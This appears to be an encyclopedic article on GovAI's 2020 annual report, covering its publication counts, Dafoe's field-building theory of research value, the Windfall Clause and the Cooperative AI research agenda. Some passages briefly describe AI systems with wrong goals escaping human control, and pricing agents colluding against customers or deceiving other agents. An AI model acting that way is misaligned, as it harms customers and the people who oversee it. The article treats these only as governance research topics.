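# The Centre for the Governance of AI's 2020 annual report

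## What GovAI was in 2020 and what its report says

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation that studies AI governance, meaning how governments, companies and international bodies make decisions about artificial intelligence and which institutions would help them decide well. In 2020 it was a small centre within the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a University of Oxford institute for research on humanity's long-term prospects. It has been an independent nonprofit since 2021. Its director, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, published a review of the centre's work, the *GovAI Annual Report 2020*, around the start of 2021. Most of the report is a list of publications, but Dafoe's opening note refers readers to an essay in which he says that most of the value of such research comes from the people it trains.

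### From Yale to Oxford

Sources disagree about when GovAI began, because it grew out of earlier groups. GovAI says its earliest predecessor was Yale's Global Politics of AI Research Group, founded in 2016. Dafoe was an assistant professor at Yale when he started the work. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that has funded GovAI at every later stage, recommended two gifts to Yale totaling $299,320 for this research. The money covered two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, and part of a year for Dafoe at FHI in Oxford.

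The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced a Governance of AI Program in its newsletter for the last quarter of 2017. Dafoe and FHI's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would lead it jointly. The programme would monitor AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but focus mainly on more advanced systems that did not yet exist. By the end of 2018 it had five full-time researchers. GovAI took the name "Center for the Governance of AI" in its report for that year to signal its growth.

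That is why GovAI now gives 2018 as its founding year, with Dafoe as founder. The forum post *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* (2021) gives the same year and mentions the groups of 2016 and 2017 only in a footnote. In *Governing AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that also funded the centre), Creighton (2018) says the Oxford programme evolved from Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center of 2015. None of these accounts is wrong, since Bostrom's centre dates from 2015, Dafoe's own group from 2016, the Oxford programme from 2017 and the present name from 2018.

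According to Creighton, Dafoe sorted the researchers' questions under three headings. "The technical landscape" covered trends in AI research and what they imply about future systems. "AI politics" covered how companies, governments and other groups pursue their own interests in AI, and the risks that result. "AI governance", in a narrower sense than the field's name, meant working out what a good international arrangement would look like and which values it should embody. Jade Leung, then a researcher in the group and a doctoral student, told Creighton that much of the work was still framing the problem, and that the group had no policy recommendations robust enough to offer for the near term. Dafoe had said in a podcast interview that in two years the research community would probably be much more substantial.

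### The report part by part

Dafoe's note, written two years later, opens with that growth. At the end of 2020, GovAI had nine core researchers and a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators (an affiliate is a researcher employed elsewhere whom GovAI counts as part of its network). Dafoe then gives figures for the year's output, names ten topics, and thanks Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council for their funding. He closes with an invitation to people who might want to work with the centre.

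The list of research comes next and is the longest part of the report. Nearly all of its seventeen entries give the authors' names, the place of publication and a summary of a few sentences. The report then lists twelve items of what GovAI calls public work. These include essays on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), opinion pieces in the *Washington Post* and *Foreign Affairs*, two podcast interviews, a reading list on AI in China and a submission to the European Commission on its AI strategy.

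GovAI occasionally mentions what happened to a piece after publication. Two of the forum essays won prizes. A guide to writing "impact statements", which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had begun to require of its authors, drew over 14,000 views, more than the roughly 12,000 abstracts that the conference received. The view count doesn't show how many people read the guide or wrote better statements because of it, but few entries include even this much evidence of a piece's reception.

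The events section covers five webinars, two workshops at NeurIPS, and a January workshop on AI and international stability held with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Ten publications by affiliates follow. Some are close to GovAI's subject, such as a paper on how AI companies could regulate themselves without breaking antitrust law. Others are far from it, including one on the economics of COVID-19 infections and another on the decline of the powers that used to order European politics. The report ends with two short paragraphs on staff, fellows and plans for 2021.

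GovAI had used almost the same layout for its 2019 report, so it is easy to set the headline figures side by side.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Core researchers | 7 | 9 |
| Affiliates and collaborators | 16 | 21 |
| Major reports | 1 | 2 |
| Academic publications | 9 | 15 |

All the figures rise. GovAI had five full-time researchers in 2018, then a core team of seven, then nine. The publication figures are harder to interpret than the staff figures.

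### What the publication counts include

The headline figures of two and fifteen add up to the seventeen entries in GovAI's list, so they evidently cover all of it, though GovAI does not mark which two entries are the major reports. GovAI's 2019 report lists six papers as accepted at a computer-science conference on AI, ethics and society, held in New York in February 2020. Five of them are also in the 2020 list. They cover whether publishing AI research helps those who would misuse it, the windfall clause (a proposal for sharing out extreme AI profits), American public opinion, data efficiency, and near-term and long-term risks, the last under a new title. The sixth, on whether to centralise the international governance of AI, is not in the 2020 list.

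The 2019 total of nine academic publications is correct only if it includes all six accepted papers. Without them, that year's list contains one major report, a doctoral thesis and three other publications. GovAI therefore counted five papers in both years, and the size of the increase depends on which year they are assigned to. As published, the combined number of major reports and academic publications rises from ten to seventeen. It rises from four to seventeen if the conference papers belong to 2020, when the conference took place, and from ten to twelve if they belong to 2019, when GovAI first claimed them.

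The second listing is defensible in at least one case. GovAI released its full report on the windfall clause in January 2020, according to *EA Organization Updates* (2020), so that entry represents new work. The public-opinion entry is harder to defend, because the full results of that survey of 2,000 Americans had come out in 2019 as that year's major report. The survey therefore accounts for two entries in 2019 and a third in 2020.

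A chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn on policy for superintelligent AI appeared even earlier, in GovAI's 2018 report, under a slightly different title. Academic publishing is slow, so a text can be a manuscript one year, an accepted paper the next and a printed one the year after. Four of the 2020 entries were still forthcoming. In 2019 GovAI listed technical reports from its own website under a separate heading, but in 2020 it put a working paper and a technical report of its own in the main list.

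Four of the seventeen publications are not about AI. One argues that women's suffrage helps explain why democracies rarely fight each other. Two concern coercion between states. The first of these is about when a threatened country believes the assurance that compliance will spare it, and the second is about whether provocation makes states more willing to fight. The last of the four is about tracing genetically engineered pathogens to their makers. Dafoe is an author of all four. GovAI lists them separately as "Other Academic Publications", but the director's note includes them in its count of fifteen, which might mislead someone who reads only the note.

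Of the entries in the annual report, GovAI had the smallest share in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report led by OpenAI researchers on how AI developers can back up their claims with evidence. It had 59 authors, and GovAI discloses that three were GovAI researchers and six were affiliates.

Without the four papers on other subjects and the six texts that earlier reports had already listed, seven remain. Two of those were forthcoming, two were GovAI's own working papers, and one was the OpenAI-led report. The other two were a long paper on open problems in cooperative AI and one on using sensitive data without exposing it. That is a reasonable year for nine people who also supervised students and ran workshops, but it gives a different picture from fifteen against nine. There is no sign that GovAI set out to inflate anything, and it claims "5 op-eds/blog posts" for the year when its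 own list has six.

### What the report leaves out

The report contains no budget. Dafoe names his funders but doesn't say how much each gave, although two years earlier GovAI had published sums: £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy to FHI as a whole, $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, and a $250,000 grant on which GovAI collaborated with the political scientist Baobao Zhang. Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 for GovAI's general support, to pay for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. Good Ventures' page on the same grant, *Centre for the Governance of AI*, dates the award to May 2020. The visitors are very probably the two senior fellows and the visiting researcher whom GovAI welcomed that year. If so, this one grant paid for a good part of the growth that Dafoe celebrates.

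GovAI also didn't compare its results with any targets. It had promised in its 2019 report to run both a spring and a summer group of fellows in 2020 and to hire more people. A year later it wrote only that it had run "another round" of the fellowship, and didn't say whether both groups had gone ahead. It mentions no failures, such as abandoned projects, rejected papers or advice that officials ignored. It mentions the pandemic as a topic for webinars and articles, but never as an obstacle to its work. Dafoe does concede that the centre's research covers "only a small fraction of the problem space", but he is describing the size of the problem, and in context the remark supports his case for a bigger team. An outsider can learn from the report what GovAI did in 2020, but not whether it did more or less than it had hoped, or whether the work was good value for money.

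In his 2018 director's note, Dafoe called the governance of AI "the most important global issue of the coming decades" and added that it remained highly neglected. In 2019 he again called it the most important issue but no longer said it was neglected. In 2020 he wrote that it "will become among the most important global issues", which no longer ranks it first and puts the claim in the future tense. Dafoe gives no reason for the change. The pandemic might have made him more careful about ranking the world's problems, or he may have wanted a sentence that fewer readers would dispute. One line is weak evidence that he changed his mind, particularly as the rest of the note is as ambitious as before.

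### Publication and reception

GovAI dates the report 31 December 2020 in its list of posts. This date is probably a formality, since the 2018 and 2019 reports are also dated the last day of their year. The best evidence for the real date is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from 14 January 2021, in which Markus Anderljung, a member of GovAI's staff, linked to the report and described it as recently published.

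The post has a score of 11 in the EA Forum archive, where readers vote posts up or down. Only seven of the fifty posts listed there for 4 to 14 January scored lower. Two of its five comments raised points, and the others were replies and thanks. One reader noticed that the link led to the report for 2019. In another comment, a reader pointed out that two neighbouring papers in the list had the same description, and asked where to find a talk by Dafoe, since the report linked only to the conference's website. Anderljung corrected the first link and supplied one to the talk.

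The report no longer contains the duplicated description, but part of the error may remain. The entry for the paper on sensitive data still lists the same February conference as the entry above it, and GovAI's list of papers accepted there includes no such title. Nobody on the forum asked about the research itself, the money or the counts. The previous year's report had received even less attention. Anderljung had invited questions in the same words in *GovAI 2019 Annual Report*, and no one had responded.

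## Two views of how AI governance research does good

GovAI's annual report gives one sentence to how its research is meant to help. In it, Dafoe writes that it is very unclear what form the problem will take, both in the technology and between states, and that this calls for "a diverse portfolio of expertise". For the reasoning, he cites his September 2020 essay *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020), the Effective Altruism Forum's most highly voted post that month. Dafoe goes much further in the essay, arguing that written answers make up only a small part of the value of such research.

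Dafoe wrote mainly for longtermists, people who give great weight to effects on the far future. Their chief worry is existential risk, meaning human extinction or some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

### Three pictures of advanced AI

Dafoe describes at least three ways people imagine advanced AI. In the superintelligence picture, one or a few AI agents far surpass humans in thinking, perhaps after rapidly improving themselves. If such an agent had the wrong goals, people could permanently lose control. Governance matters because developers who expect the winner to take everything have a reason to cut corners on safety. Whoever wins must also settle who controls the system and who shares in its benefits.

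In the ecology picture, many AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies, together outperform humans at the tasks that matter, but no single agent dominates. Dafoe's example is Robin Hanson's book *Age of Em*, in which machine minds displace people economically without a superintelligence ever taking over. In the general-purpose technology picture, AI resembles steam power or electricity. Even quite ordinary systems could reduce workers' share of income, make surveillance cheap for authoritarian governments, or upset the balance between nuclear powers. Dafoe thinks most economists and policy analysts hold something close to this view.

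The pictures can all be partly true, but they draw attention to different harms. Many analysts, particularly those with a superintelligence in mind, think mainly about misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly by someone malicious. An accident is unintended harm that the developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. In both cases, somebody could have averted the disaster shortly beforehand with better motives, more care or more skill. Dafoe adds structural risk, where it is hard to identify anyone who could have done this. For example, the combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, and nobody can trace these to one group's negligence or malice.

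A longtermist might object that sprawl isn't an existential risk. Dafoe answers that indirect causes can matter as much as direct ones, just as policies against smoking can do more about cancer than chemotherapy does. AI could raise existential risk indirectly by making a great-power war more likely or leaving democracies less able to deliberate.

Where to put money and people depends on which picture of AI is right. If superintelligence is coming soon, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. If AI is more like electricity, the danger is spread across many scenarios, and the field needs people who understand subjects such as antitrust law, nuclear strategy and labour markets. Dafoe gives weight to all three pictures, so he wants a broad portfolio. He would like longtermists to build a "Metropolis", with dense connections to computer science, social science and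 policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island".

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify spreading effort across many problems. A donor who is unsure which of three problems matters most might still do best by giving all their money to the likeliest one. Breadth makes sense if extra effort on any single problem has diminishing returns, or if nobody can acquire the missing expertise in time once it becomes clear which problem matters most. Dafoe states neither condition, though the second fits the rest of his essay. He admits that breadth makes priorities harder to set, because someone who gives a little weight to everything can't rule much out.

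### From research to decisions

In Dafoe's account, research has an effect by creating assets that later help someone make an important decision well. That person might be a head of state, a general, a chief executive, an AI researcher or an activist. Dafoe lists technical solutions and strategic insights, which look more like the contents of a paper than the other assets do: a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative worldview, competent and well-motivated advisers, and the credibility, authority and connections of those advisers.

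Under what Dafoe calls the product model, funding research is valuable mainly because it produces written answers to specific, important questions. The model works best when the problem is well defined. Dafoe's example is research on a COVID-19 vaccine, where funders know in advance what they want and roughly why it would be valuable, and can use a trial to check whether the vaccine works. The vaccine then protects people who have never heard of the scientists, even if the laboratory closes. A good paper has some of the same merits. Anyone can read it, find its mistakes and use it without asking the author, which is hard to do with a network of talented people. Dafoe also gives less flattering reasons for the model's popularity: researchers need a concrete story to tell grant-makers, and their careers depend on publications.

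He prefers the field-building model, in which most of the value of research comes from its effects on the people who take part and on their field. Research brings experts from other disciplines to AI governance and improves their skills in it. It gives authority and prestige to people with thoughtful views on long-term risks. It also widens the network, so that the field can take in more newcomers, and gives senior researchers a way to screen, train and place them. Suppose a young lawyer spends a year on a paper about AI and antitrust, and hardly any officials read it. The year was mostly wasted under the product model, but it was valuable under the field-building model because she now knows the law and some of the technology, has met the people who work on both, and can help when an official calls her five years later.

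GovAI was in a good position to take this view because its main funder already shared it, though the director and the funder could both have been wrong. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists GovAI as an example of broad field-building, alongside scholarships and career advice. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, similarly says in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that its early AI safety work focused on institutions and talent pipelines. GovAI was therefore probably under less pressure than most research centres to promise a concrete product.

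### The 80% estimate

Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product. For AI safety research, which tries to make the systems themselves safe, he thinks the product accounts for a larger share of the value, but still less than half. He had led a governance research group for several years, but he gives no method for either figure and words both as guesses.

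It is unclear what would make Dafoe's 80% right or wrong, but one way to interpret it is to compare two losses. In one, all of GovAI's papers vanish unread on the day the authors finish them, but the authors keep what they learned. In the other, the papers circulate as usual, but the authors all leave for unrelated careers. Dafoe's figure would mean the second loss is about four times as bad as the first. But the two overlap, because Dafoe counts authority among the assets outside the product, and authors gain no authority from papers that nobody reads. An exact split therefore makes little sense, and it is safer to read the estimate as "well over half".

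Evaluators can still assess the parts separately. Caribou Digital's *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (2022) covers a grant programme in a related field. The evaluators first had to reconstruct the theory behind the programme, which its founders had only implied. They reviewed more than 200 documents, surveyed grantees and held 30 interviews. They then separately assessed the programme's outputs, its effect on how well informed companies and public bodies were, changes in policy and practice, and the growth of the community. Grantees aren't neutral sources, and this method won't produce a percentage either, but a funder would still learn more from it than from Dafoe's figure.

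### The nuclear example

The essay's best argument, which doesn't depend on the number, is that people who try to plan for a problem learn things they can use when it arrives, even if the plan itself fails. Dafoe regards international control of AI as one of the field's most important problems, but he predicts that any attempt to solve it on paper many years in advance is "almost guaranteed to fail". Too much depends on what the technology turns out to be, which governments are strong and what they fear. Dafoe says he has still learned a great deal about the problem by trying, though he would find it hard to put what he learned into writing.

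He illustrates this with the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells imagined such a weapon in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see that the world would have to control it. When governments tried to do so in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on things Wells couldn't have foreseen, including Soviet-American bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe concludes that the world needs experts on many subjects who can adapt what they know to the problem in front of them and have trusted access to people in power.

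Half a year later he and Waqar Zaidi published a much fuller history of the episode, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021). In their account, the US secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal in January 1946. The committee turned to a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime bomb laboratory. By March they had a plan for a United Nations authority that would own all mining and refining of nuclear materials and run every activity with military uses. President Truman then gave the negotiations to the financier Bernard Baruch, who changed the plan so that no country could veto action on atomic matters and the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources first. The Soviet Union replied with its own proposal, and in December it abstained in the final vote, which everyone understood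 as a veto.

Much of this supports Dafoe. Oppenheimer's colleagues knew little or nothing about atomic energy and could not have drafted the plan without a scientist. Scientists also predicted the date of the first Soviet bomb better than General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, but Groves controlled the secret information and Truman believed him. Serious work on international control started late, largely because the bomb was secret until August 1945. The plan relied on "denaturing", a speculative method of making reactor fuel useless for weapons, and other scientists criticised this soon after the plan became public. A larger field that had started a few years earlier might have caught the mistake.

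The outcome fits less well. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and many American leaders didn't want to give theirs up. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviets. The consultants' plan depended on cooperation between the two countries, as Los Alamos National Laboratory points out in its own account, and relations were getting worse by the month. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough. So in the case Dafoe chose, having the right experts ready would probably have led to a better plan but the same arms race. He and Zaidi do allow that policymakers with radically more foresight might have changed the result, and a research field could try to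 spread foresight. But they list that possibility, along with Stalin dying in 1945, among "distant counterfactuals".

Access was also a problem, even for scientists who met presidents. Niels Bohr, the most senior physicist to raise the alarm, met Roosevelt in 1944 and left thinking he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt saw him only as a possible security risk. Oppenheimer's first private meeting with Truman went so badly that it helped to keep him out of later policymaking. The scientists were unhappy when Baruch took over, but could do little about it. This supports Dafoe's point that access matters. It also suggests that access depends on politics and personal chemistry, which a research centre can do little to change through research. Zaidi and Dafoe advise experts to study the political landscape and find allies, and suggest that this may be worth more than a little extra academic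 work.

The story also fits the product model better than Dafoe allows. Wells influenced people he had not trained by publishing a book, without building a field. The consultants wrote their plan in a matter of weeks to answer a specific question from the government. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single observation, and that governments controlled early nuclear technology while private companies develop most AI. The episode is good evidence that a plan needs experts who can write and rewrite it at short notice, but it is little evidence of how to divide the value between those experts and the plan.

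### Whether a larger field makes better decisions

Under the two-stage model, a centre could train people and improve its reputation for years without changing what ministers and companies decide. Jason Green-Lowe, a political advocate, makes a version of this complaint in *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He estimates that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate, thinks the ratio should be reversed, and finds most of the research too abstract to help much in politics. He grants that a new field needs some abstract research but thinks AI governance has largely finished that job. A more recent post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, puts the ratio at about 3.6 to one in American AI safety and proposes judging governance work by the minds it changes. Both estimates come from people who want more money for advocacy, so the exact ratios deserve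 some caution.

Dafoe could accept much of this. His list of assets includes a shared perception of the risks, and he doesn't measure success in papers either. They differ on timing and on which kind of person the field lacks. Green-Lowe thinks the field must not delay, whereas Dafoe in 2020 was preparing for decisions he expected to come later.

Advocates also had a reason to hold back. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants in this area, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that the funder lacked the strategic clarity to know which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, or even which would do more good than harm. An advocate with the same uncertainty may campaign for the wrong law, so building general competence looks safer. But if nobody can tell which goals help, field-building could also do harm by giving more authority to people who care about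 long-term risk. The model depends on these people having good judgement when decisions have to be made, and Dafoe says little about how anyone would find out beforehand whether they do.

A researcher at the University of Cambridge offered a friendlier alternative in a comment on the essay. The researcher wrote that colleagues there would agree with much of it but found it helpful to think of their strategy in four parts: understand the risks, develop solutions together with policymakers and technologists, put these into practice through extensive engagement, and foster a global community. The commenter thought this had a lot in common with the field-building model. One useful difference is that the Cambridge strategy makes getting ideas adopted part of the researchers' own job, so others can see if they fail at it, whereas Dafoe leaves the decisive second stage to somebody else later.

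Dafoe points out that field-building still depends on good papers. He compares it to government support for basic science, where agencies choose projects on their merits, although the public case for funding them rests on by-products such as trained people and new businesses. If researchers should write good papers under either model, the two differ mainly in small choices. A field-builder will give a promising topic to a beginner who has more to learn from it, or hire from a discipline the field lacks.

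The field-building model could also explain why GovAI's 2020 list includes four papers that have nothing to do with AI. A paper on women's suffrage and peace doesn't answer questions about AI, but it might help the centre's political scientists gain standing in their discipline. The same reasoning would justify almost any respectable publication, so a director who relies on it needs another way to tell good years from bad ones, such as whether decision-makers consult the centre's people and act on their advice.

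### How GovAI's emphasis has moved

Dafoe qualified his preference, writing that the product model becomes more appropriate as governance problems come into focus, grow urgent and demand a written solution. His extreme case is drafting a constitution for an important new institution, though even there he expects the drafters' unwritten knowledge to matter. In GovAI's *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance*, he and Alexis Carlier described much of the field's work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", a chance to create lasting institutions, and observed that several notable institutions had already appeared in 2020.

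GovAI has since changed how it describes its purpose. In GovAI's review of 2021, the acting director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that the centre was still "building a global research community" to help humanity through the transition to advanced AI. He planned to explore doing more field-building and policy work. In its report for 2024, GovAI (2025) described its mission as helping institutions make better decisions about AI governance. A year later, GovAI (2026) wrote of helping decision-makers "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI". In both of these newer reports, GovAI says it does this through analysis to inform these institutions and training to relieve their shortage of experts.

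GovAI's stated mission in 2021 was to build a research community, but by 2024 training experts was one of two ways it aimed to serve decision-makers. Mission statements are written partly for donors, so the new wording is weak evidence of a change, but the work has changed too. In Dafoe's essay, trained people are largely a by-product of research. GovAI now has a separate team for developing talent, and for 2026 it planned a track for fellows who would work on things like communications and operations instead of traditional research. Some of its research has also moved closer to the product model. In 2025 one of its researchers compared the cost of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found the totals similar. An official can use that finding without meeting the researcher. GovAI also received more requests for expert advice from companies and governments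 than before, as expected under the field-building model, although the requests don't show that the advice improved decisions.

Dafoe's own emphasis has moved further towards people. He left for the AI company DeepMind in 2021, having informally advised two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. He later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he thought he could do more from inside the company, where he would understand decisions better and reach more of the people who made them. One lesson he takes from history is that in a crisis a lot depends on who is in the room and what ideas they bring. When he looks back on GovAI, he praises its "great work and great people" and names several of the people, but doesn't mention any specific work.

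This is the 2020 theory with the research stage mostly left out. Dafoe also wants to strengthen decision-makers who have the right character, and he considers Hassabis and Legg extremely impressive in this respect. He may well be right, but they are his employers, and an adviser on a company's payroll has reasons to think well of its leaders that an outside researcher lacks. Outsiders also can't check his private advice the way they could check a paper.

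## What the main papers proposed and what followed

Under the product model, a paper is worth producing if people use its answers. One way to test the model is to see who used GovAI's papers from 2020. There is enough evidence to do this for four pieces of work: a proposal for sharing AI profits, a research agenda on cooperation, an argument about publishing dangerous research, and a group of texts on ethics statements. Most of the others are harder to trace, including *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, in which Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe ask what makes a product deserve a government's highest attention, and studies of intellectual property, antitrust law and data efficiency.

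### Sharing out an AI windfall

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI companies sign a binding contract, long before they have much to give away, to donate part of their profits if these ever become extremely large. As a rough threshold, they suggest a yearly pre-tax profit of 1% of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year). The money might support people who lose their jobs to AI, or reduce the inequality that would follow if a handful of shareholders received most of the gains.

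O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that directors of an American company may lawfully sign. Directors must act in the company's interests, which makes it hard to justify giving away a fifth of its profits. But the company will probably never have to keep the promise, so signing costs very little in expectation, and it may improve relations with employees, customers and governments. This argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, so the proposal depends on companies signing early, before the prospect of a windfall makes it harder to commit.

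O'Keefe and colleagues offer an illustrative schedule that works like income tax bands. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share owed of the profit within the band | Share owed of all profit at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.8% |

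Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expects world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. On the next $2.412 trillion, up to 1% of world output, it owes 1%, or $24.12 billion. On the remaining $2.32 trillion it owes 20%, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the profit. The company always keeps at least half of what it earns above a threshold, so it has no reason to stop just short of one.

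These profits are enormous by historical standards. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of world output and would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20% band. They included the 1% band partly so that signatories would get used to paying while the sums were small, and partly because a company that had already paid would struggle to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

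A reviewer who assesses AI safety organisations for donors every year doubted that the clause does much to reduce existential risk, particularly compared with, for example, encouraging AI companies to merge. This is a fair objection if the main danger is losing control of an AI system, since the clause only takes effect if someone builds a very profitable system and people survive to receive the money. The proposal's defenders replied that a future in which advanced AI serves only a few shareholders would also waste most of humanity's potential. That makes the clause relevant to longtermists, though the risk it addresses is different from extinction.

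The same reviewer, a former equity analyst, raised two economic problems. One is that the clause discourages investment. An investment that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% donation, which is too little for a risky project. The example uses the top donation rate, which applies only to profits above a tenth of world output. At the 20% donation rate, the same investment would return 11%, so the clause would still discourage investment, but less. O'Keefe accepted that the clause would discourage some innovation and that his report had not dealt adequately with the economic case against taxing capital.

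The other problem is that signing could put a company at a disadvantage, because investors would rather put money into a rival that hasn't promised to give its profits away. If the more public-spirited companies are the ones that sign, the clause could help the less public-spirited ones win. O'Keefe later thought the best answer was for a company to issue a special class of shares when it signs, which would be worth little at the time and held in trust. Later investors would then know exactly what they were buying, although they might still prefer a rival without such shares.

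The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) objects in *Predistribution over Redistribution* that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree, which CIP would prefer to prevent. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a later legal analysis, finds several differences between English and Delaware law that could make the clause difficult to enforce in the United Kingdom.

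No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI knew about the proposal, since it had helped pay for the report and O'Keefe was working there when it came out. In 2020, OpenAI already had a related arrangement that capped its first investors' returns at one hundred times their original investment. It dropped this cap when it restructured in 2025.

GovAI says that the clause inspired the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies, to launch its Shared Prosperity Initiative. Some other evidence supports this. O'Keefe and colleagues thank Katya Klinova for her help with their report, and in 2021 she and Stephanie Bell presented the Partnership's report on shared prosperity at a GovAI seminar. But the Partnership's report is about designing AI products so that they benefit workers, which is closer to CIP's view than to the clause. GovAI probably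 helped to start the initiative without persuading the Partnership of the clause itself.

The Windfall Trust is the organisation that most plainly descends from the clause. The Future of Life Institute, which also funded the original report, names the clause and asks whether it could supply a fund in which everyone on Earth holds a share. The trust's name matches one of the sketches in O'Keefe and colleagues' appendix. It has since become an organisation with its own chief executive. In its profile *Adrian Brown*, the International Anti-Corruption Conference describes the trust as a nonprofit that helps governments and other institutions prepare for job losses, concentrated wealth and a shrinking tax base. So it now works largely on public policy, whereas O'Keefe had thought companies would be easier to persuade than legislatures.

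### Anthropic's public benefit fund

The closest thing to a windfall clause at a leading AI company came in October 2026, when Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) set out a plan to commit 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a baseline. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested paying in shares instead of cash and tying the obligation to a company's market value as possible variations on their schedule.

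The fund differs in other respects. The clause is a contract with an outside body that could sue if the company didn't pay, whereas Anthropic will own its fund outright and its board will decide whether to make the later additions. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to limit powerful companies' control over where the money goes. They suggested publishing the reasons for decisions, letting people challenge them in court, or even electing some of the decision-makers. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, point out that such a company-owned fund faces looser disclosure and spending rules than a foundation. The accounting scholar Brian Mittendorf told them that the announcement was more a statement of future intentions than an act.

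Anthropic's plan is more generous than the clause in one way, because it doesn't depend on a windfall. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which makes 5% of the company worth about $75 billion. Under the clause's illustrative schedule, Anthropic would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed 0.1% of world output, now more than $100 billion.

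There is little evidence that GovAI deserves credit for this. Pollard and Grantham-Philips don't mention the clause, and companies were setting aside shares for charity long before 2020. Bostrom had already described a "windfall clause" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with a threshold of perhaps a trillion dollars a year. O'Keefe and colleagues added the schedule, the legal analysis and a list of ways the plan could go wrong. People at Anthropic may well have read their work, but that alone wouldn't show that it changed what they did.

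### A research field with its own foundation

GovAI's most concrete claim of influence concerns *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Dafoe wrote with seven co-authors, six of them at DeepMind. Problems of cooperation arise when agents could all do better by acting together but may fail to. Examples include drivers merging into one lane and governments negotiating arms control. Dafoe and his co-authors wanted AI researchers to study these problems as a distinct subject and to build systems that cooperate well with each other and with people, and that help people cooperate with one another.

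"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" divides the abilities needed for cooperation into four groups. The first, understanding, includes predicting what others will do and working out what they want and believe. The second is communication, which is difficult when each agent has a reason to mislead the other. The third, commitment, means making promises or threats that others have reason to believe. For example, a self-driving car that can reliably commit to letting another car in saves both of them from hesitating. The fourth is institutions, the rules, reputations and organisations that make cooperation worthwhile even for agents who don't trust each other.

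This differs from the usual AI safety problem of getting one system to do what its owner wants. Two perfectly obedient systems could still ruin a negotiation if their owners have conflicting aims. Systems can also cooperate too well; companies' pricing systems, for example, might learn to collude against customers. Understanding others better can make an agent better at deceiving them. Dafoe and his co-authors acknowledge these dangers, so they don't assume that every advance in the field would be good.

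The yearly reviewer found that much of the paper was about coordination between humans, with little on some possibilities peculiar to AI, such as two systems rewriting themselves to pursue a shared goal. This is a reasonable complaint about a paper that proposes a new branch of AI research. But economists and political scientists have studied human cooperation for decades, and researchers in the new field should not ignore their work.

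In its review of 2021, GovAI wrote that the paper "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation", the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research and supports doctoral students in the field. In 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors. They distinguish miscoordination, where systems with compatible aims get in each other's way, from conflict and collusion. The subject has become more practical since 2020 because companies now use many AI agents that interact.

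The foundation has the same subject and name as the paper and was founded within months of it, so the link between them is very strong. It is less clear how much would have happened without the paper. The money came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grant-maker that also funded GovAI. Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, had already published a research agenda on cooperation and conflict between AI systems, so people close to this donor were interested in the subject before Dafoe's paper. The paper probably determined the foundation's form and who supported it, but without the paper, a donor with the same interests might still have funded similar work under another name.

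The case also doesn't fit the product model neatly, because the paper lists questions and answers few of them. Its main result was an organisation that pays people to work on those questions, as Dafoe would expect under the field-building model. But the organisation needed the paper, which DeepMind researchers helped write, to define what the money was for.

### When publication helps attackers

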